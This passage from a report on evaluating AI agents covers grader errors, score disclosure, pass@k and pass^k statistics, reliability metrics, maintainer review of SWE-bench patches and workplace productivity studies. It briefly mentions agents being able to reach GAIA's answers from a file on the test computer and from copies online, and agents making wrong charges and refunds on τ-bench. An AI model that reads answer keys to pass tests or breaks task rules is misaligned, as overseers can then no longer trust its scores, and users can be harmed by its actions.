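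The tie is an average across models with different results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11 points higher with the Generalist, while o3 scored 11 points lower. The Generalist still trailed for seven of the nine models, down from eight, though usually by only a few points.

Many of the recovered passes are also weak evidence of skill. Most came from tasks where the database should stay unchanged, which an agent can pass by doing nothing. On tasks that required a change, the Generalist's score rose only from 28% to 33%. But all 23 recovered runs on those tasks contained the required change, so the agents had done the work and received no credit.

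Liu also found the grader's own actions in the agents' records. To work out the correct final database, τ-bench replays the reference solution with the same software the agent uses, and this adds the reference steps to the agent's list of actions. HAL saved that list, and 68% of its 2,334 public airline records contain steps that the agent never took. In 58 records, the agent used no tools, but the record shows the complete reference solution. Anyone reviewing these records for cheating or good practice could credit or blame the agent for the grader's steps.

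### Old runs under a new grader

Benchmark developers also correct their graders, which can change a leaderboard even if nobody reruns an agent. Liu tested this by regrading saved τ²-bench runs with different versions of the benchmark's software.

The developers had announced that a new version of the banking tasks would change scores. Regrading moved Google's Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth among 17 entries. A new version of the airline tasks changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks without warning that old and new scores might not be comparable. Scores on four older sets of runs changed by between −7 and +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places.

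The largest score change came from a regrading error. For four sets of telephone support runs, the regrading software misread how the runs had been recorded and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. It issued warnings but still produced scores that were 59 to 82 points too low.

Correcting a benchmark's grader can make old and new scores incomparable while barely changing how agents rank. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re repaired 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks to create version 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents, but the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958.

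HAL's maintainers reproduced all three errors Liu reported in their data and added notes to the leaderboard within five weeks. As of November 3, 2026, they had not recalculated the published numbers. Liu's audit covers only two leaderboards, so it cannot show how common such errors are. Both teams are unusually open, and nobody could have found these errors without the published logs.

### Why Operator scored 87% and 68.6%

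OpenAI reported that Operator, its web-browsing agent, succeeded on 87% of tasks in WebVoyager, the benchmark that uses live websites. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, measured 68.6% with a revised set of 535 tasks and stricter rules. Several differences could have contributed to the gap:

- **Tasks.** The researchers removed questions that a model could answer from memory, such as the men's 100-metre world record, and added harder ones. OpenAI had removed an unknown number of tasks from the original set.
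- **Website.** An agent now fails if it finds the answer on a site other than the one named in the task. The original tasks let it switch to a search engine.
- **Dates.** The new tasks ask for dates a fixed number of days ahead. Evaluators of the original benchmark had to replace expired dates themselves, and a date further ahead can mean more clicking through a calendar.
- **Retries.** An agent gets another attempt only after an outside problem, such as a site outage. A person may solve a CAPTCHA for it, which should raise the score.
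- **Grading.** Two people judged every run using written criteria. OpenAI did not say how it graded its runs.

A rough calculation suggests that the change of tasks explains only part of the drop. About 15% of the original tasks were the easy kind the researchers objected to. If Operator had passed all of those, removing them would have lowered its score only from 87% to about 85%. About 10% of the revised tasks need deeper reasoning or more steps, and if Operator failed all of those, its score would fall to 76%. The remaining 8 points would have to come from the other rules, the grading, or changes to the websites or Operator itself.

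Which figure better measures Operator's success rate depends on what the user needs. The stricter one suits a company that wants an agent to stay on approved websites, while someone who only wants the answer might not care where it came from. Akkil and several colleagues work for Emergence AI, which makes a competing web agent.

Other published WebVoyager scores have similar problems. Browser Use, which reported 89%, removed 55 tasks as impossible. It also had people recheck runs marked as failed or unclear, but not those marked as successful. Skyvern, which reported 85.8%, made some tasks easier, for instance by accepting a recipe rated 4.5 stars when the original task asked for five.

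### Memory, processors and time

The computer an agent works on can also change its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) tested the same Claude model and scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different limits on computing resources. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement of the recommended amounts.

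Two separate effects produced this rise. As resources increased to three times the recommended amount, the crash rate fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Above three times, the success rate rose by almost 4 percentage points while the crash rate fell by only 1.6, so agents were solving tasks that they could not solve before.

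In one task, agents have to fit a statistical model. Some start by installing several large software packages, which can use up the available memory before they write any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need little memory. Raising the memory limit therefore helps agents that rely on large packages more than those that write their own code.

On SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points in a test of 227 tasks with ten runs each. Anthropic recommends doubting any lead of less than 3 points unless the two setups are documented and matched. Its engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because models respond more slowly when demand is high, but they did not measure the effect.

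Limits on time and money also affect scores. Anthropic lists time limits as a source of variation but doesn't quantify their effect. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to choose resources for version 4.0 that would not affect the results. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes reached the eight-hour limit, and it used more than three times as many tokens as Claude Opus 5. A spending limit can have a much larger effect, as with GPT-5's 16-point rise on SWE-bench Pro.

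### What benchmark papers disclose

Readers can allow for these differences only if evaluators report them. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) begins with two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for what seemed to be the same model. The reports used different scaffolds, and an afternoon of reading did not settle which score to cite.

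They then scored the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older tests in which a model answers questions or writes short programs. Each paper could earn 0, 0.5 or 1 for its description of each of five items: the benchmark version, the scaffold and environment, the model settings, the cost, and the types of failure. The older tests had no scaffold to describe, so they scored those papers on the other four items.

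The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older ones 0.66. Among the agent papers, AgentBench scored highest at 0.70, while SWE-bench and GAIA each scored 0.20. None of the agent papers gave the cost of running the models or identified the exact copy of the software environment.

The extra item on scaffolds raised the agent papers' average, although the researchers suggest the opposite. In their table, the agent papers averaged 0.44 on that item, and without it their overall average would fall to about 0.36. The gap between the two groups comes from the items on which both were scored.

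One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and some scores were close calls. For example, SWE-bench received zero for its scaffold, although the original paper did not test agents. The sample covers the papers that introduced the benchmarks rather than today's leaderboards. It supports the claim that these well-known papers left out important details, but it is too small to estimate how much agent research in general discloses.

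### Comparing models or whole products

Companies buy models with scaffolds, as in Claude Code or Codex, so when comparing models for purchase, it is generally fair to give each model its best scaffold. A shared scaffold can favor some models over others, as CORE-Agent's results for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 show, and Liu and Han found that the better scaffold depends on the model. Epoch AI accordingly reports Terminal-Bench results for each pairing of model and scaffold.

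A scaffold may win a comparison simply because it had more tuning. A developer that tries many scaffolds on the test tasks and reports the best score also benefits from luck. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. At 1.5 points, the highest score among five equally good scaffolds would, on average, be about 1.7 points above their true level. Developers can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

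A comparison of whole products is also less useful to a company that plans to build its own scaffold, as most of the teams interviewed in 2025 had done. It needs results for several models in the same scaffold, preferably repeated in at least one other. In either kind of comparison, the tasks, budgets and graders have to match.

### What to state alongside a score

Two scores are directly comparable if only the thing being compared differs. Readers can check this only if each score comes with the details below. The list combines recommendations from Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, Liu, Anthropic and *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026).

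| Part of the test | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider, reasoning setting and date of the run |
| Scaffold | Name, version, prompts and tools |
| Budget | Limits on steps, tokens, time and money |
| Computer | Guaranteed and maximum memory and processing power |
| Environment | Exact copy of the software, and what the agent could reach online |
| Tasks | Benchmark version, and any tasks removed or changed |
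| Grader | Version, and any review by people |
| Runs | Number per task, rules for retries, and the share that reached the grader |
| Cost | Total tokens and price, with each model call counted once |

Most of these details are easy to report because the software already has them. If the Generalist's result had been reported as "30% accuracy, 51% of runs graded," readers would have known not to trust the 13-point gap. But when two published setups differ in several ways, readers can't tell from the details how many points each difference is worth. Someone has to rerun both agents under the same conditions.

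## Repeated runs and the consistency of agents

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much an agent's score varies between identical runs by testing three coding models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. They used two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. They ran each setup ten times, and the gap between its best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores were no steadier at a temperature of zero, which should remove the randomness, because rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can still change a word. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and an early difference could lead the agent to a different fix.

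### Three ways to count repeated runs

Suppose an agent completes a particular task with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. Three measures describe its performance over *k* runs.

| Measure | What it gives | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Chance that a single run succeeds | p |
| pass@k | Chance that at least one of k runs succeeds | 1 − (1 − p)^k |
| pass^k | Chance that all k runs succeed | p^k |

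A benchmark's figure is the average of these values over its tasks. Since nobody knows *p*, researchers run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the standard estimates:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*, so the second formula gives the share of all groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded.

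Both estimates are right on average but can be very noisy. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 out of 10 runs. Its estimated pass^8 is 2.2%, because only one of the 45 possible groups of eight runs contains no failures. With nine successes the estimate would have been 20%, and with ten it would have been 100%. An agent whose true success rate is 80% has a pass^8 of about 17%, so ten runs are far too few to estimate pass^8 for a single task.

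### Two agents that both score 80%

Suppose agent A succeeds 80% of the time on every task. Agent B always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| pass@2 | 96% | 92% |
| pass^2 | 64% | 68% |
| pass^8 | 17% | 51% |

B's pass^8 is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6^8, or about 51%. Nearly all of it comes from the tasks B never fails.

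pass@k is useful when failed attempts are cheap and someone can recognise a success, as when a programmer runs good tests on several attempted repairs and keeps one that passes. pass^k is useful when an agent does the same job again and again without supervision. But it does not give the chance that eight different customers will all be served well. If their requests are a random draw from all the tasks, that chance is 0.8^8, or 17%, for both agents. B's advantage is that a company can find out which half of the tasks it always completes and give it only those.

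Real agents look more like B. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the model Devstral-2, in a simple scaffold, had a pass@1 of 63.5% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, its pass^5 would have been only 10%. Its pass@5 was 76.2%, so about a quarter of the tasks would remain unsolved after five attempts. DeepSWE-preview, a smaller model in another scaffold, was less consistent between runs, with a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass^5 of 15.5% and a pass@5 of 52.9%.

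Comparing these measures can also show what training has changed. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 business tasks. Its pass@1 on the banking tasks rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. Across all tasks, the trained model was clearly better at pass@1, but the difference was no longer statistically significant at pass@5 and had almost disappeared at pass@20. Training seems mainly to have made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes do.

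### How much chance affects a score

A benchmark score depends on chance in the runs and on which tasks were chosen. Milletarì and Kundu combine these two sources of uncertainty in one formula for a benchmark with *M* tasks and *N* runs of each:

variance of the score = (V + W/N) / M

*V* is the variance in the agent's success rate *p* across tasks, and *W* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. For agent A, *V* is 0 and *W* is 0.16. For agent B, *V* is 0.04 and *W* is 0.12. With one run of each of 500 tasks, the variance of the score is 0.16/500 for both agents. The standard error is the square root of this, about 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval around a score of 80% runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

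| Runs per task, 500 tasks | Standard error, agent A | Standard error, agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 0.6 points | 1.0 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.9 points |

Extra runs reduce only the error caused by variation between runs, so they cannot replace extra tasks. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu calculated a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have given 2.5 points, which is far too small. The formula also assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of the work in question. More runs cannot correct for SWE-bench Verified drawing nearly half of its tasks from Django.

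Small leads on a leaderboard are even less certain, because both scores contain error. If two agents score around 80% in single runs on 500 tasks and their errors are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 points, so a lead would have to be about 5 points to be statistically significant at the 95% level. Comparing the agents task by task lowers this threshold, because both face the same easy and hard tasks. For two agents with B's pattern of strengths, it would fall to about 4.3 points with one run each and 1.4 points with ten runs each. A 2-point lead from single runs is weak evidence that one agent is better, even on those 500 tasks.

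Counting successes on each task also shows gradual improvement. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves. It then uses a paired statistical test that can detect when an agent goes from solving a task in one of three runs to solving it in two.

### Twelve measures of reliability

pass^k rises when an agent becomes more capable as well as when it becomes steadier. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy, the average success rate. They drew on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can be deadly, and chose twelve metrics in four groups. All run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

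| Group | What the metrics cover | An exact definition |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, and use of time and money across runs | Outcome consistency: (2p̂ − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| Robustness | Tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Prompt robustness: accuracy with reworded instructions divided by accuracy with the originals, capped at 1 |
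| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Brier score: 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is confidence from 0 to 1 and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | 1 minus the share of tasks with a violation times the average severity of those violations (0.25, 0.5 or 1) |

Agent A would score 0.36 on outcome consistency, and agent B would score 0.52. An agent that always fails would score 1, the same as one that always succeeds.

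The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using only the Brier score for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The paper's first version, from February 2026, covered 14 models. The June revision covers 15 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers tested them on GAIA's 165 public questions and on 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out 24 that earlier research had found faulty. According to the paper, they ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time, changed data formats and asked each agent how confident it was in its work. GPT-4o judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

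Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Most agents handled failing tools well, but some did much worse when the same request was phrased differently. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Newer models broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

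### Corrections and newer results

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the team's updated results. The original formula for outcome consistency mistakenly gave a task zero unless all its runs ended the same way, an error that four readers noticed independently. Under the corrected formula, a task with four successes in five runs scores 0.36 instead of 0. The team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file on the test computer and from copies online, and blocked access to both.

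The general trend remained after these corrections. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two new Gemini models were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but their reliability rose more slowly. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

The tracker also shows how faulty tasks affect these measures. The table compares averages calculated from two Holistic Agent Leaderboard pages, the *Benchmark* page for the 26 sound airline tasks and the page for all 50. Each page lists 13 agents, with results that predate the correction to the formula.

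| Average of 13 agents | All 50 tasks | 26 sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 44% | 62% |
| Consistency | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Predictability | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Safety | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Predictability improved because a wrong answer key makes an agent that correctly reports success look overconfident. Consistency did not change, because a faulty grader can reject the same good work every time. Repeated runs therefore cannot reveal a faulty task unless someone checks the grader too.

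### Does reliability really lag behind accuracy?

How reliable an agent appears depends heavily on how reliability is defined. The next table uses the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku. The figures are consistent with three runs of each task, not the five described in the paper. For example, 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs. The last two rows are calculated from accuracy and outcome consistency.

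| 26 sound airline tasks | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Tasks with the same outcome in all three runs | 19 | 20 | 21 |
| Tasks passed in all three runs | 1 to 3 | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |

Outcome consistency barely rose because Claude 3 Haiku already produced consistent results, most of them failures. But the number of tasks passed in all three runs rose at least as fast as accuracy between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Many users would call that an improvement in reliability, as would many engineers, who usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this definition but argue that it does not yet suit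 agents, whose tasks and conditions are too open-ended. They offer their metrics as a practical starting point.

How the metrics are combined also affects the trend. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score, and even Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.98 on it here, so that third had almost no room to rise. Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth. Differences in the order of an agent's actions also lower the overall score, even if every sequence succeeds.

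Predictability has the opposite problem, because the Brier score depends on accuracy. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. Most agents in the paper were badly overconfident on τ-bench, so some of their apparent gain in reliability there may be a gain in accuracy.

Reading the metrics separately is therefore more informative. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends many of the same measures but rejects a composite score. It asks testers to set a minimum for each measure before the runs begin, so good robustness cannot make up for poor rule-following.

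Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give reasons in *New Paper* why they could be wrong. They chose the metrics before running the experiments, but accept that the choice was partly subjective. They also concede that although reliability improved more slowly than accuracy, its progress was not necessarily slow. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the last. Between the two GPT models in the table, the failure rate fell by 48% and the distance between overall reliability and a perfect score fell by about 40%, so the gap between progress in accuracy and reliability is small when measured as a reduction in the remaining shortfall.

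The study is also small. With 26 tasks, the standard error of GPT-5.5's accuracy is about 7 points, and the difference in outcome consistency between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 amounts to one task. Using three runs also overstates agents' consistency. A task that an agent passes half the time should score 0 for outcome consistency, but with three runs it scores 0.33 on average. The researchers used one scaffold for each benchmark and acknowledge that setting the temperature to zero where possible may have overstated reliability.

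The results support the conclusion that agents still vary between runs, and that higher accuracy does not guarantee better confidence estimates or less sensitivity to wording. They do not establish that agents in general are becoming dependable much more slowly than they are becoming capable.

The tracker does not include the leading models of late 2026, but *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage data analysis, has some evidence about them. It ran agents three times on tasks labelled "go", "divert" and "stop". On the "stop" tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it either passed all three runs of a task or failed all three. GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent on "go" tasks than on "stop" tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on "stop" tasks. On "divert" tasks, 11 of the 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero. Consistency in newer models thus still depends on the type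 of task as well as the model.

### Making an inconsistent agent usable

An inconsistent agent can still be useful if something catches its failures. Suppose agent A can try a task up to three times and a perfect checker recognises success. It will then succeed 99.2% of the time and need 1.24 attempts on average. With an imperfect checker, some failures get through. If the checker accepts every good result and a share *f* of bad ones, and the agent keeps trying until one is accepted, the share of accepted results that are good is

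p / (p + (1 − p) f)

For agent A, 97.6% of accepted results are correct if the checker accepts a tenth of bad results, but only 88.9% are correct if it accepts half of them. More attempts would not raise either figure. Retries are also suitable only when a failed attempt does no harm, as with a code change in a sandbox, but not an email to a customer, which cannot be taken back. They do not help with tasks that the agent never solves.

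In many deployed systems, a person checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without review. Review takes time, and a company can save much of that time only if the agent can identify its doubtful results. The metric for this is the probability that the agent gave higher confidence to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 0.57 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.72. Even with this improvement, many failures would remain among the results that looked safe.

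A company can instead run each type of request many times before release, automate the types the agent always completes and send the rest to staff. This would suit agent B much better than agent A, provided that real requests resemble the tested ones. The number of runs needed depends on the failure rate the company can tolerate. Rabanser and colleagues think that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%. Showing even the lower figure with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. A perfect record in 78 runs, the number behind each model's score in the table, could still mean a failure rate of almost 4%.

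## Benchmark scores compared with human review and workplace results

An agent that passes a task's tests on every run may still write code that the project's maintainers would refuse to merge. Researchers have asked maintainers to review agents' work to find out how often this happens. Others have studied what changed in companies and open-source projects after programmers began using agents.

### METR's review by maintainers

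In March 2026, METR published a direct comparison between SWE-bench Verified's grader and maintainers' decisions. Four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 pull requests written by agents. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The pull requests came from Epoch AI's runs with five models, released between mid-2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5).

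METR also had the maintainers review 47 of the original human fixes, chosen at random. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the pull requests, but not which ones. They reviewed each change on GitHub, in a private copy of the project as it stood before the fix, and either accepted it or asked for revisions and gave the main reason. They could not run the project's automatic checks, so METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. It also asked them not to object if a change lacked new tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

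Of the 296 pull requests, 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests. The main analysis covers these and assumes that maintainers would have rejected every change that failed. To check this assumption, METR had maintainers review the 31 that had failed. They found that the tests had wrongly rejected a fix in only one of 27 tasks.

### Adjusting for the 68%

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although their projects had already merged all of them. On average, they still rated the human fixes as 90% of the way to being ready to merge. Much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches, on which competent reviewers can differ.

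METR therefore divides each agent's acceptance rate by 68%. If an agent attempts 100 tasks, passes the tests on 60 and has 34 changes accepted, the unadjusted gap is 60 − 34 = 26 percentage points. The adjusted acceptance rate is 34 / 0.68 = 50%, so the adjusted gap is 10 points. The test score needs no adjustment because all the human fixes pass the tests.

Across the five models, the gap between the test pass rate and the maintainer acceptance rate averaged 34.9 percentage points before adjustment and 24.2 after, with a standard error of 2.7. Together, these figures imply that the average agent passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would accept its changes on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

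The standard error probably understates the uncertainty in the gap, because METR's calculation treats the 68% as exact. With only 47 human fixes, the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, which were already in their projects. If they accepted any for that reason, both the 68% and the adjusted gap are too high.

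Correcting for faulty tests could also reduce the gap. METR found few wrongly rejected fixes among the 31 changes it examined, but it did not choose them at random. OpenAI's engineers found overly strict or unrelated tests in many SWE-bench Verified tasks. If maintainers would have accepted a tenth of the changes that failed the tests, the adjusted gap would shrink by about 6 points but still be large.

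### Why the maintainers said no

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some changes did not fix the reported problem or contained bugs, some broke other code, and others worked but were of poor quality, for example because they were too long or did not follow the project's conventions. The tests missed the first two kinds of fault. Whether the third kind matters depends on how the code will be used. A programmer who needs a quick repair for a private script might accept clumsy code that the maintainers of a project with many contributors would reject.

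Maintainers' reasons for rejecting code that passed the tests varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing changes functionally wrong. Claude Opus 4 often wrote working but poor-quality code where earlier models had failed outright, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

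METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do a task that the model completes half the time.

| Model | Changes that passed the tests | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
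| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first on both measures. GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties with the oldest model by the maintainers' decisions. The times are rough estimates because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate. Still, the table suggests that a model's leaderboard rank may not match how maintainers would rank it.

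### Trend and limits

The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, which is not significant at the 5% level. When METR included only models that had been the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The trend also varied by project, and on scikit-learn acceptance rose faster than test scores.

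The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The results were similar when METR used a more lenient standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being ready.

Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, and better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems, so METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. The issues were also old, and all the agents used the same scaffold. The study includes no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it cannot show how maintainers would judge Claude Fable 5, which passes the tests on 95% of the tasks.

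An earlier experiment suggests that the problem also affects larger changes. METR (2025) examined an agent's work on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The human versions changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. The agent's code often worked but was not usable as written because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. METR's own staff reviewed the code.

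### Did AI make programmers faster?

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. In the abstract that Willison quotes, METR reports that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

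Of the studies in this section, this one has the strongest design for showing cause, because tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI and should otherwise be alike on average. But the result applies to a narrow group of people using early-2025 tools on large, established projects. One participant was working on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

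METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Dubach reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero difference.

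By then, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore probably missed the tasks for which AI was most useful, and random assignment could not correct for that. Developers had also started running several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long any one task took. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably speed developers up, and by more than the raw data suggest. The 19% slowdown is now a historical result, and METR has no reliable estimate to replace it.

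### A company that ordered twice the output

A company's records avoid the refusal problem because they include everyone who works there. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

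The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, about 2.1 times as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the increase does not seem to come from splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Developers worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

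To estimate how much of this AI caused, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after that person started using AI, then adjusted for the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if a developer's output rose by 30% while the colleagues' rose by 10%, the estimated effect of AI would be a rise of about 18%, since 1.30 / 1.10 is 1.18. This removes the effect of anything that changed for the whole company in the same month.

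By this method, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level as use accumulated. Some of the remaining growth may be due to AI too, for instance if better tools helped everyone at once, so He et al. put AI's total effect between 1.5 and 2.1 times. The estimate could be wrong because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and a productive developer uses more AI partly because there is more work to do. Two other statistical methods gave smaller average gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, though He et al. argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

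The share of pull requests that reverted earlier ones fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the measure is coarse because it misses bugs that nobody has noticed and bugs that someone fixed without reverting the original change.

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The company's target was a count of merged pull requests, which did not measure how they were reviewed.

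### From code to releases

Developers can merge more code without finishing more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work interactively with a programmer, and agents that work alone. They used a matched event study, which compares developers who start using a tool with similar developers who do not, before and after the start date.

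Commits, or saved changes to the code, rose by a cumulative 40% after the first generation, 140% after the second and 180% after the third. MIT Sloan reports that the 180% rise in coding activity came with much smaller increases later in development, of 50% in projects and 30% in releases. IT Brew gives separate figures for interactive agents, which raised the number of lines written by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

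The researchers' explanation is that people still have to do part of the work between writing code and releasing it, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula from economics shows how strongly this can limit the gain. With equal weight on AI's work *A* and people's work *H*, both starting at 1, it becomes:

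output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *A* rises by 180% to 2.8 while *H* stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but the example shows that coding can rise by 180% while releases rise by only 30%.

Matching does not rule out other causes. A developer may start using an agent because a big project is about to begin, and would have written more code anyway. But that developer might also have released more, so this bias would not easily explain why the gains shrink between code and release. The researchers also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces but no increase in total usage, so releases are not a final measure of value either.

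### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI measures whether its agents finish the jobs its own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports the success rates given earlier, including the rise from 23% to 46% on tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours.

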